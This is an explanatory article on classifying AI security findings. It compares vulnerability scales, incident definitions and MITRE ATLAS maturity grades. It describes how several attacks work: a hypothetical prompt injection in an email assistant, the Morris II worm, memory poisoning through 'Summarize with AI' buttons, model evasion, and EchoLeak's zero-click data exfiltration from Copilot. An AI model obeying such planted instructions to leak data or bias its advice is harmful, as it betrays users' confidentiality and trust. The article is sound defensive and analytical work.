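# How AI security research separates laboratory attacks from attacks on real systems

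## What vulnerability, proof of concept, near miss and incident mean

AI security research studies how attackers can make an AI system leak data, take actions its owner did not authorise, or stop working, and how developers can prevent this. Researchers regularly publish working attacks on chatbots, coding assistants and other AI products, and there is no sign that anyone hostile has used many of them. News outlets cover these attacks alongside thefts and break-ins with real victims, and use the words "vulnerability", "exploit", "incident" and "near miss" for both. Security agencies, standards bodies and incident databases define some of these terms precisely, but their definitions do not always agree.

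Weakness, vulnerability and attack are the oldest and most settled terms. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024), a paper on how to report AI security problems, takes its definitions from ordinary cybersecurity. A weakness is a type of bug or fault that can lead to a security error. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, application or process that a threat could exploit or trigger, and an attack is the realisation of a threat. A vulnerability therefore exists whether or not anyone attacks it. Once it is public, it may carry a CVE, an identifier from a shared international list of software vulnerabilities.

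### From laboratory attack to realised harm

In a hypothetical case, a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's mailbox, answers questions about it and can send messages on the customer's behalf. A researcher suspects that it is open to prompt injection, in which an AI system follows instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads. In the suspected attack, an outsider would email such instructions to the customer. The next time the customer asked for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant would read the email and forward private correspondence to the outsider.

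The researcher begins with a laboratory attack, which is an attack on a model or system that researchers set up or control. She connects a model of the kind the company uses to a mailbox of made-up messages, gives it a tool for sending mail and runs the attack 50 times. The attack works 40 times, which is good evidence about that model with those instructions and that tool. But the company's assistant may have stricter instructions than the ones she wrote, and the company may also filter incoming mail, which her copy doesn't do.

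To get evidence about the product, she needs a live demonstration, which is an attack on the product as shipped, using her own accounts or with permission. She buys two accounts, keeps the default settings and sends the email from one to the other. If her test messages arrive at an outside address, she knows that the company's real instructions, filters and permissions failed to stop the attack on that date. She then also has a proof of concept, meaning working code or steps that show how to exploit a vulnerability, but she has no evidence that anyone else has exploited it.

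The usual next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, embargoes the details for 45 days by default. Under the policy in its *Publication Decision*, the embargo can end early if attackers start to exploit the flaw or its details become public.

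Showing that someone attempted an attack requires evidence that further testing cannot produce. Suppose the company searches its mail logs and finds that a stranger sent similar messages to eleven customers, none of whom had agreed to a test. The filter caught all eleven. Investigators now need the messages, some reason to think the sender meant them to work, and some assurance that the sender was not another researcher running a careless test. The last can be hard to establish because such a test and a hostile message may look identical in a log.

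Suppose the filter missed a twelfth message and the assistant obeyed it. This would be successful exploitation in the wild, meaning that a hostile actor has used a vulnerability against a system without its owner's permission. A record of the assistant's outgoing mail could prove it. Proving realised harm, a consequence that a real party suffered, also requires evidence of what the messages contained, who read them, and what followed, such as a fraudulent payment or the exposure of medical details. An outsider who obtains only a customer's lunch plans has exploited the vulnerability but may have harmed nobody.

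Real cases do not always follow this order. Attackers may find a flaw first, in which case forensic evidence comes before any laboratory work.

### The questions that decide production exposure

Production exposure means the conditions that let an attack reach a deployed system. A sound demonstration can still threaten few or no customers if those conditions are rare.

- Is the tested version the shipped one? A vendor can change a hosted AI product overnight without giving it a new version number, so the date of the test matters as much as the product's name. A result on a bare model leaves open what the product built around it would do.
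- Are the defences on? The email company might filter incoming text, ask the customer to confirm before the assistant sends anything, or block mail to unknown addresses. If the attack works only with confirmation switched off, the number of exposed customers is the number who switched it off.
- What access does the attacker need? Here an email address is enough, so almost anyone could try. An attack that requires a login at the victim's company, or a victim who pastes in the planted text by hand, has far fewer possible users.
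- What may the system do? An assistant that can only summarise mail might mislead its reader. One that can also send mail can give away the contents of the mailbox.
- Who was affected? The answer may be the researcher's own test accounts, customers who received a blocked message, or customers who lost data. A write-up that reports only that "users" were at risk has left this open.

A fix also changes the answers. If the company repairs the assistant on its own servers, every customer's exposure may end at once, but if customers must install an update, each one stays exposed until they install it.

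### How software security records exploitation

People working in ordinary software security had to separate laboratory attacks from attacks on real systems long before AI assistants existed, and they built scales to do it. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has its own maturity scale, but the general-purpose scales cover far more software.

The best known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, maintains. It rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Base metrics describe the vulnerability itself, threat metrics describe what attackers have or are doing, and environmental metrics describe a particular deployment. In version 4 the evidence of use sits in a threat metric, Exploit Maturity, for which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* gives four values:

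- Unreported: the analyst knows of no public proof-of-concept code, no reported attempts and no publicly available tools that make attempts simpler.
- Proof-of-Concept: exploit code is public, but the analyst knows of no reported attempts and no such tools.
- Attacked: either someone has reported attacks, "attempted or successful", or tools that simplify an attempt are available, publicly or privately.
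- Not Defined: the analyst has no reliable threat intelligence. This is the default, and the calculation treats it as Attacked.

So a vulnerability can be rated "Attacked" without any attack, because a toolkit is enough. One that nobody has investigated gets the same score as one under attack, a worst-case assumption that FIRST chose deliberately. These rules make the label poor evidence of real attacks. Prompt injection is harder still to classify, because the exploit may be a paragraph of ordinary text that anyone can paste into an email, and it is hard to say where a proof of concept ends and a tool for unskilled attackers begins.

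Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for deciding how urgently to act on a vulnerability, has a separate entry for exploitation. CERT/CC gives this entry, *Exploitation*, three possible values. "None" means there is no evidence of active exploitation and no public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means a typical proof of concept is public or the vulnerability has "a well-known method of exploitation". "Active" requires "shared, observable, reliable evidence" that real attackers are using the exploit in the wild, together with credible public reporting. In an earlier version, the proof-of-concept value also covered widespread hearsay and private evidence that its holder attested to but did not share. The current version has dropped both.

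SSVC also treats a lack of evidence differently from CVSS. If analysts search adequately for exploit code and find none, CERT/CC tells them to record "None". Because that entry describes only the present, CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advises SSVC users in its own guide to time-stamp their answers. It is less clear how the method applies to AI. CERT/CC lists types of weakness, including SQL injection and path traversal, that analysts could always mark as having a proof of concept. Prompt injection is not on the list, though its method is arguably just as well known by now.

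The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited in the wild, has the strictest test for evidence of use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, which dates from an earlier federal patching directive, sets three conditions for entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of active exploitation, and a clear remedy such as a vendor's update. Active exploitation means that an actor executed malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Ease of exploitation, scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not count towards entry. CISA counts failed attempts, even against a machine that was never vulnerable or a honeypot (a decoy that defenders set up to catch intruders), because the actor intended to succeed and the attack took place in the wild.

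In the invented case, the researcher's live demonstration would not qualify for KEV, while the stranger's eleven blocked emails might supply the evidence of exploitation. Even then, the flaw might not be listed, because it may have no CVE and, if the company fixes it centrally, customers may have no action to take. The wording about "malicious code" also fits awkwardly, since the attacker sent a paragraph of English. Absence from KEV is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked an AI product. Bieringer and colleagues similarly complain that the CVE system's scope and categories developed around conventional software, whereas attacks on AI tend to work across many models and are hard to reproduce without disclosing somebody's model or data.

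### Severity is a separate measurement

News reports often attach a single number to a vulnerability, usually the CVSS base score. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that this score measures severity, not risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* explains that vendors issue the score for a reasonable worst case, in which an attacker exploits the flaw in an environment with no mitigations. The default calculation assumes that every CVE has a working exploit, but the same guide puts the share with known exploits at three to five per cent.

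The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the main public source of severity scores, supplies base metrics but not threat or environmental metrics. A reader who looks up a score of 9.3 there learns how bad exploitation could be, but needs other sources to find out whether it has happened.

FIRST also shows how exposure changes a score, using the example of a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device and has a base score of 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if there is also an intrusion prevention system that can recognise and block the specific attack, although the flaw itself is the same. Adjustments can also raise a score. FIRST says an analyst should raise the estimate when a function normally requires high privileges but the organisation gives those privileges to users without checking who they are. It recommends that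 organisations validate a defence before counting it in a score, which is sound advice for AI products too, because announcing a filter is easier than establishing that it is reliable.

US federal practice now treats these quantities separately. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive to federal civilian agencies, bases patching priorities on four factors, listed in CISA's bulletin as asset exposure, KEV status, exploit automation and technical impact after exploitation. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) described the change as a move away from CVSS severity scores. An outside body can assess the last three factors once for everyone, but only the agency can determine whether its own copy of the software is exposed to the internet.

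According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, and must also check for signs that an intruder has already got in. CISA analysed a single large agency of its choosing and found that 1 per cent of the agency's vulnerabilities had to be fixed within three days, while 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade. Sorting the vulnerabilities by base score alone could not have separated these groups.

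### Incident, hazard and near harm

Security writers and AI policy writers define "incident" differently. The cybersecurity definition that Bieringer and colleagues adopt covers any occurrence that "actually or potentially jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, so an incident need not cause harm. They also include incidents found through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. By that standard, the blocked emails are an incident, and the researcher's live demonstration may well be one too.

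The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation whose definitions many AI policymakers use, starts from harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health;
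- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation both count as harm to property, so stolen mail would qualify once it had cost somebody money. The same event or circumstance is an AI hazard if it "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards.

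The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, defines incidents more broadly than the OECD does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition: "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment", with an AI system implicated. Because this includes near harm, events that the OECD would classify as hazards can enter the database as incidents. It also includes alleged harm, so a credible accusation can be enough for an entry, whereas KEV requires reliable evidence of exploitation. Counts from the database and KEV therefore differ in both subject and standard of proof.

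The schemes would give roughly these results for the invented email finding. The KEV column covers only the evidence of exploitation, not the CVE or the remedy.

| Evidence so far | CVSS Exploit Maturity | SSVC exploitation | KEV evidence test | OECD term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory attack, unpublished | Unreported | None | Fails | Hazard, if harm is plausible |
| Live demonstration, working steps published | Proof-of-Concept | Public PoC | Fails | Hazard |
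| A stranger's attempt, blocked | Attacked | Active, with credible public reporting | Passes, if planted text counts as malicious code | Hazard (near miss) |
| Data stolen and a customer harmed | Attacked | Active, with credible public reporting | Passes, on the same condition | Incident |

CVSS, SSVC and KEV all reflect whether a real attacker has tried an attack, but not whether it harmed a customer. The OECD divides events mainly by whether they caused harm, so it groups blocked attacks with research findings. An AI product can therefore have had "no incidents" in OECD terms even if attackers target it every day.

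Even people who work together disagree on whether a security incident requires harm. *When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI site that shares authors with the position paper by Bieringer and colleagues, treats every security incident as a harm event. The paper's own phrase, "potentially jeopardizes", does not require harm. The post is more convincing in its practical complaint that harm-based reports omit what defenders need to know about attackers. Bieringer and colleagues count 29 fields in the OECD's common reporting format, and none covers who the attacker was or what the attacker could exploit. Someone with only such a report could learn who was harmed but still be unable to judge who else is exposed. Legal reporting duties use even narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the EU's AI Act.

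### Two senses of near miss

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, its general law on network and information security, defines a "near miss" in Article 6 as an event that could have compromised the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services, but that was successfully prevented or did not materialise. The stranger's blocked emails fit this definition well. The researcher's live demonstration is a poor fit because her attack succeeded, even though the data's owner had consented to it.

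In aviation, where the idea is most familiar, a near miss also has to be a real event. The US Federal Aviation Administration counts a near midair collision when aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and a collision is possible, or when a pilot or crew member reports that a collision hazard existed. A collision in a simulator may teach an airline something important and lead it to rewrite its procedures, but it isn't reported as a near midair collision because no aircraft were in the air.

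In this narrow sense, a near miss is a real event that stopped short of harm. Some writers on AI security use the phrase more broadly, for any attack that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has used. There is a fair argument for the broader use. If a flaw was in a shipped product for months and the first person to find it happened to be friendly, customers escaped harm partly by luck, which is much of what people mean by a near miss. This argument is strongest when researchers have demonstrated the attack on a live product with default settings. It is much weaker for a laboratory attack on a copy of the product, because nobody has shown that customers were exposed.

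The broad sense of "near miss" requires neither production exposure nor evidence of an attempted attack, so a laboratory copy and a widely used product get the same label. A count of near misses in this sense will also rise when more researchers look for them, even if attackers do nothing new and products get safer.

The narrow sense of "near miss" also has gaps. It excludes a dangerous flaw that a researcher found and a vendor fixed before anyone tried to exploit it, though people may learn more from that flaw than from a clumsy attempt that a filter caught. It also misses attempts that no log recorded or that a vendor chose not to disclose. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries build surveillance of near misses into their detection systems, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent. They list the line between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's open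 problems.

An attempted attack is also different from a near miss, even in the narrow sense. Under KEV, an attack on a honeypot is evidence of exploitation, even though it puts no customer in danger. A near miss can also happen without a hostile actor. If the researcher mistyped an address and sent her test email to a real customer, and the customer's assistant stopped to ask for confirmation, that would be a near miss in the narrow sense.

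## MITRE ATLAS: grading attack techniques by evidence of use

KEV and the CVSS threat metrics record whether attackers have used a particular software flaw. MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) records similar evidence about methods of attack, such as poisoning an assistant's memory, which may work on many products and may never get a CVE. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes ATLAS free online and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave on ordinary computer networks. In a fact sheet, MITRE (2023) said the contents come from attacks observed in the real world and from realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. ATLAS includes both, so readers need labels to tell them apart.

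ATLAS is a matrix whose columns are tactics, meaning an attacker's aims, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. Under each tactic, MITRE lists techniques for achieving it, some of which have narrower sub-techniques. For example, AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) has a sub-technique called Memory (AML.T0080.000). Case studies are separate entries that each describe one attack step by step and link the steps to techniques.

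The catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 edition. EC-Council, a security certification body, later counted 170 techniques and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable figure for September 2025 is 112.

### Incidents and exercises

MITRE classifies each ATLAS case study as an "incident", which is an attack that somebody carried out for real, or an "exercise", which is one that researchers or a red team staged. Unlike an incident under the OECD's definition, an ATLAS incident need not have harmed anyone.

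The Morris II worm is an exercise. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi set up email assistants, tested them with three AI models (Gemini Pro, GPT-4 and LLaVA), and sent in a message containing a prompt that the model would copy into its own output. The assistant stored the message with the rest of its mail. When it later used that message to write a reply, the reply carried the prompt to another mailbox, where the next assistant stored it too. The worm spread without anyone clicking on anything, and the researchers used it to send spam and extract personal data.

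The researchers ran Morris II only on assistants they controlled, so it is a laboratory attack. Their results are good evidence that a prompt can spread between assistants that read and write email automatically, but not that the worm would get past a commercial service's safeguards.

PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes ATLAS data, lists the PyTorch compromise of December 2022 as an incident with an unknown actor. PyTorch is a widely used library for building AI models. Somebody uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component that PyTorch's experimental "nightly" build needed. People who installed that build on Linux between 25 and 30 December could receive the malicious package, which collected information and files from their machines.

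An ATLAS incident does not always have a clearly hostile actor behind it. In this case, BleepingComputer reported at the time that a person claiming responsibility had described the package as security research and promised to delete the data. If that was true, the uploader was a careless researcher rather than a thief. The "incident" label is still right, because the people who installed the package had not agreed to a test and their files left their machines.

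MITRE's fact sheet also describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million. According to the ATLAS case study, two people in China bought photographs of strangers, turned them into video and got the login check to accept the video as a live face. They then used a shell company to issue false invoices through the tax system. In this case, unlike the PyTorch entry, an AI model made the mistake the attackers wanted, and realised harm followed.

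"Exercise" covers an equally wide range, so readers can't tell from the label alone whether a case involved an attack on a working system. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* describes an exercise from 2020 in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy mishandled, and used them to make the production model approve requests that it should have refused. Microsoft learned far more about its own exposure from this exercise than any email provider can learn from Morris II. In another exercise, from 2019, researchers at Brown University built their own version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had partly withheld, using what OpenAI had published about it and without breaking into any system.

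EC-Council calls all 57 ATLAS case studies "real-world". CyberDefenders describes ATLAS as a collection of real-world cases that adversaries use, and its first example is the Microsoft exercise. MITRE is partly to blame, since it describes the website in its own fact sheet as documenting "real-world reported case studies". The phrase is defensible for the Microsoft test, which took place on a real system, but misleading for an experiment on assistants that the researchers built themselves.

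### Three grades for techniques

In September 2025 MITRE added a field called technique maturity to the ATLAS data, defined as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. It has three values:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red team exercise, or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, has shown that it is effective.
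- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

A technique counts as "Realized" once an attacker has used it, whether or not it caused harm. The line between "Feasible" and "Demonstrated" depends on what counts as realistic. Morris II ran on assistants built for the experiment, which suggests "Feasible", but those assistants used commercial models and did what email assistants do, which suggests "Demonstrated". MITRE's short definitions do not settle which grade applies.

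In 2026, MITRE added a filter to the matrix that lets security teams display only the techniques with a given grade. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe it as a way to separate "emerging versus mature threats". They also report that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, and that the project behind the filter helped to produce more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies. Banks, security vendors and other large companies contributed. Their contributions broaden the evidence, but an attack is more likely to appear in ATLAS if its victim or discoverer takes part.

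The entries from AML.T0000 to AML.T0020 in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, cover 52 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE grades 24 of them Realized, 22 Demonstrated and 6 Feasible. Many of them are preparatory steps, such as looking for information and acquiring equipment, so the proportions may well differ in the rest of the catalogue.

A broad technique often has a higher grade than the specific methods under it:

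| Technique | Its grade | Sub-techniques graded Realized | Sub-techniques with a lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Realized | None | Datasets, Models and AI Agent Configuration (all Demonstrated) |
| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Realized | AI Software, Data, Model, AI Agent Tool | Container Registry (Demonstrated), Hardware (Feasible) |
| Develop Capabilities | Realized | None | Adversarial AI Attacks (Demonstrated) |
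| Manipulate AI Model | Realized | Embed Malware | Poison AI Model, Modify AI Model Architecture and Modify Prompt Construction Logic (all Demonstrated) |

The last row, "Manipulate AI Model: Realized", is the easiest to misread. The only realized method listed beneath it is hiding malicious code in a model file, so that the code can run when a victim loads the file. A reader may instead think the label means that criminals have retrained a model to misbehave on command. Hidden code is a serious problem, but it is close to ordinary malware, and scanning the file is a sensible defence. Scanning for code would do little about a model whose weights an attacker had altered.

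Low grades can also mislead. MITRE grades searching preprint repositories for information about a target as Demonstrated, but grades reading journals and conference proceedings for the same purpose as only Feasible, although any attacker can do both. The difference presumably reflects which activity somebody recorded, so a Feasible grade sometimes indicates little more than a missing record.

### Memory poisoning since February 2026

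Many AI assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, such as a preferred writing style or the details of a project. MITRE D3FEND's *Memory*, an entry in MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, repeats the ATLAS definition of the attack on this feature. An adversary uses prompt injection to plant a false memory, which then affects later conversations. The memory might contain an instruction to leak private chats, or it might quietly promote something the adversary chooses. MITRE added the technique to ATLAS in September 2025, in the same release as the maturity field.

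Five months later, Microsoft (2026) reported that its security researchers had found companies doing this for marketing. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. On some of these buttons, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and identified 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Most of the prompts were short, but a few contained whole paragraphs of advertising copy for the assistant to remember.

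Because nobody staged it, this is much better evidence of use than a laboratory could supply, though it is weaker as evidence that the attacks worked. An email containing a link does not show that the recipient clicked, that the assistant saved the instruction, or that anyone later received worse advice. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The report opens with a fictional finance chief who acts on a poisoned recommendation and signs a contract worth millions with a fictional vendor. Its examples of a bankrupt business and a child in an unsafe online game are also hypothetical.

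There is no sign that the report had changed the ATLAS grade by spring 2026. A third-party copy of the entry for AML.T0080, insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, stored in April 2026, lists the parent technique as Demonstrated. So does PromptRiskDB's page of the same title from May, which links no case study to the technique. Neither site names the ATLAS release it used, so the copies may lag behind MITRE's data. They also show only the parent technique's grade, and a sub-technique's grade can differ, as the table above shows. MITRE publishes monthly releases, so it may have changed either grade since.

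The insidejob page also says "Demonstrated" means that the technique works "in research or controlled environments". This drops MITRE's distinction between an academic setting and a realistic system, and it does not fit the 31 companies' websites, which were neither research nor controlled environments.

The case for upgrading the technique to Realized seems stronger than the case for leaving its grade alone. MITRE has a reason to leave it, since a technique becomes Realized when a threat actor uses it and Microsoft stresses that every case involved a legitimate business and not a "threat actor". But the users had not agreed to the instruction, and an assistant that obeys it will give biased advice whether a criminal or a marketing department wrote it. ATLAS's definition of the technique also explicitly includes promoting a hidden agenda. A security team that used the spring grades to filter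 the matrix for Realized techniques would miss one that dozens of companies were trying on the public.

However, promoting the technique would give a recipe site's attempt to attract more visitors the same grade as the tax fraud. The simplest remedy would be a case study that records who planted the prompts and that Microsoft observed attempts but no confirmed harm.

### What one grade can hide

ATLAS grades techniques, not products. It grades Evade AI Model as Realized, and the tax fraud alone would justify that. The fraud involved one country's login check, but the grade covers evasion of any model, including malware detectors and airport face recognition. The technique's entry also doesn't name the incident behind the grade. A hospital choosing an image classifier can learn from the entry that real attackers use evasion, but whether anyone can evade that classifier depends on how exposed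 it is in the hospital's own production system.

A single incident is enough to raise a technique's grade, and later fixes do not lower it, because the grade depends on whether a threat actor has ever used the technique. This makes the grades suitable for a historical catalogue but a poor guide to present danger. A technique that worked once in 2019 on a system that no longer exists can have the same grade as one that criminals use every week.

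Another problem is that attackers may use an AI system without attacking it. Of the 24 realized entries between AML.T0000 and AML.T0020, MITRE tags seven as relevant only to general enterprise systems, not to predictive, generative or agentic AI. These seven include acquiring consumer hardware, using stolen accounts, obtaining software tools and obtaining generative AI. Criminals do use generative AI to write phishing emails and make deepfakes, but the victim of a phishing email may not own an AI system. The realized grade is therefore hard to reconcile with a definition that requires an incident targeting one.

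The SesameOp case has the same ambiguity. Malware on a victim's network received its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that developers use to build assistants. Zenity, a security company, contributed the case study and also a technique covering attackers who use AI service interfaces to hide their operations. PromptRiskDB lists the API as the target, but Microsoft, whose investigators discovered the malware in 2025, described misuse of the API's normal functions, not a vulnerability in it. The intrusion was against the network's owner, for whom the use of an AI company's servers mattered mainly because it made the traffic look innocent.

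Defenders still have good reason to catalogue such cases, because they need to recognise the traffic, but they should not count them as evidence that AI models are easy to subvert. ShadowRay, another ATLAS incident, raises a related difficulty because the attackers targeted the software that runs AI workloads, not a model.

ATLAS and KEV also cover different events. PromptRiskDB shows three CVEs, each linked to an AI case study, that CISA has not listed as known exploited. The records may still be consistent, because the case study may be an exercise, the attacker may have got in without exploiting the flaw, or the flaw may not have met one of KEV's other conditions.

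### Academic threat models and attackers' practice

The scale addresses a long-standing complaint among researchers that academic work on attacking AI had drifted away from what attackers do. The best-known statement of that complaint is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). A gradient here measures how each small change to an input would change a model's output. An attacker can use it to find a change to a photograph that no person would notice but that makes the model misread the picture. Computing a gradient normally requires the model's internal parameters or a close enough copy of them.

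Apruzzese and colleagues presented three case studies from industry and then analysed recent papers on attacking machine learning from the leading security conferences. In one case study, criminals tried to get phishing websites past a commercial detector that analysed images of the pages. They used tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, which take a few minutes and require no knowledge of the model. The researchers concluded that real attackers prefer cheap, simple methods, and that many security teams had therefore given low priority to defending against sophisticated ones. They asked academics to describe threats more precisely and to include the attacker's costs.

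The case studies have a gap that would have been hard to close, because companies can study only the attacks they notice, and clumsy attacks are easier to notice. A carefully computed change to an image might pass the detector and never reach an analyst. The case studies therefore show that simple attacks are common and work, but they give weaker support to the title's claim about what attackers never do.

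In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) listed what the six attacks most studied by academics require of the attacker. An attack that alters training data, for instance, requires some way to reach the data. They then surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to see whether those conditions held. They found that every threat model applied to somebody's system, but that researchers often assumed the attacker had information about the model or its data that outsiders frequently could not get.

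The survey could show that a company's set-up would allow an attack, but not that anyone had tried it. It also relied on practitioners to describe their own systems accurately. For evidence of use, Grosse and colleagues turned to actual cases. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (2024) combines earlier reports with new ones in a database of 32 AI security incidents. Many stemmed from failures to follow ordinary good practice in security and privacy. Thirty-two is a small number for a worldwide search, although companies have little reason to publicise such failures.

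The 2026 ATLAS grades fit this picture fairly well. MITRE grades both evading a model and obtaining published attack software as Realized. It gives only the grade Demonstrated to developing new attacks on AI models and to building a substitute for the victim's model, the step Microsoft's red team took in 2020. Attackers therefore appear to fool models, and to borrow tools for doing so, without using much of the mathematics in the academic literature.

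But these grades call for the same caution as the phishing study. MITRE notes that attackers can use a substitute model entirely offline. Victims would be unlikely to see that work, and so unlikely to report it.

Two developments since 2025 have changed the argument without overturning it. AI products are now worth attacking for what they can do, as well as when a model stands between a criminal and some other goal. MITRE grades poisoned tools for AI agents as Realized and cites a case in which a malicious tool server stole users' private data. Agents connect to tool servers for extra abilities, such as sending email, so whoever controls the server may receive everything that passes through it. The attack doesn't require computing gradients because, as in the PyTorch compromise, the victim installs something that looks useful.

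Language models have also reduced the expertise that attackers need. In much of the older literature, attackers needed a model's parameters or a large number of queries. A marketing department can poison an assistant's memory with a sentence of English and a button, and Microsoft found free software for creating such buttons. So the objection by Grosse and colleagues that academics assume too much access applies less to prompt injection than to the attacks they surveyed. Researchers can still make wrong assumptions about the rest of the product, including its permissions and filters.

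### Defending against attacks that are still rare

A company still has reason to defend against some techniques graded below Realized. The grade depends on somebody noticing an attack, identifying the technique and reporting it, and an attack hidden in a memory that the user never checks could easily go unnoticed. If companies wait for the first recorded incident before they defend against a technique, somebody will already have been a victim, and the losses from the face recognition fraud show that a single incident can be expensive.

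Use of an attack technique can also spread faster than companies redesign their products. When Microsoft's researchers investigated why so many sites were using similar prompts, they found a ready-made software package and website plugins that their makers advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory". A site owner who can install a plugin can use these tools. A company that waited to see this campaign before starting work on memory protections would have been late.

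Almost half of the 52 entries counted above are Demonstrated, and no security team has the money to treat them all as urgent. Money spent on an exotic attack is also not available for stolen passwords, which are on the list as Realized. It is better to compare the cost of a defence with the damage the attack could do to the particular product. Letting users see and delete what an assistant has stored about them is cheap, and it is useful even without an attack because assistants also make mistakes in what they save. Microsoft already offers this in Copilot, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry recommends hardening an assistant's memory even though it lists no case study. Protecting a model against attackers who build an exact copy of it costs much more. A bank whose fraud model decides large payments might reasonably pay for that now, while a shop that only uses its model to recommend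 products can wait for better evidence.

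## EchoLeak: an attack on a shipped product with no known victim

EchoLeak worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant, whereas Morris II spread only between assistants its creators had built. Copilot runs inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs and can search the emails and files its user can access. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, but nobody has reported a victim of the attack.

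Aim Labs, the research arm of the start-up Aim Security, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The team had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and finished the repair that month. On 11 June Microsoft published an advisory for the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, and Aim published its research.

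The whole process took about three times as long as CERT/CC's default embargo of 45 days. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that this was unusually long, partly because the flaw was new and Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing.

### How data could leave without a click

EchoLeak is a prompt injection that arrives by email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the account of the people who found it. The attacker emails an employee of a company that uses Copilot and words the planted instructions as if they were meant for the employee. Microsoft's filter for instructions aimed at Copilot let this email through.

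The email does nothing until the employee uses Copilot. To answer a question, Copilot retrieves material that seems relevant and passes it to a language model along with the question. If the employee asks about a subject that the email mentions, Copilot may retrieve the email together with internal documents. The model then follows the planted instructions to pick out sensitive information and put it into a web address in its answer. The employee's program contacts that address automatically while displaying the answer, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

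Two more defences should have prevented the last step. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the page that displayed the answers could load images only from approved sites. Aim found a way past both. In an early version of the attack, the employee had to click a link in Copilot's answer, but the final version required no click.

"Zero-click" therefore means that the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything, but the victim still has to ask Copilot a question. SC Media pointed out that Aim's own video shows the victim asking about a subject from the attacker's email, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes the same trigger. Goldman's article instead gives the impression that Copilot reads the mail in the background and acts on it unprompted.

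### Who was exposed

Almost anyone could have attempted the first step. The attacker needed an employee's email address but no account at the company, and Ravia reports that Copilot did not restrict who could send the email. The message still had to pass the company's ordinary spam filter. Reddy and Gujral assume it would, which is reasonable for a plain text email with no attachment.

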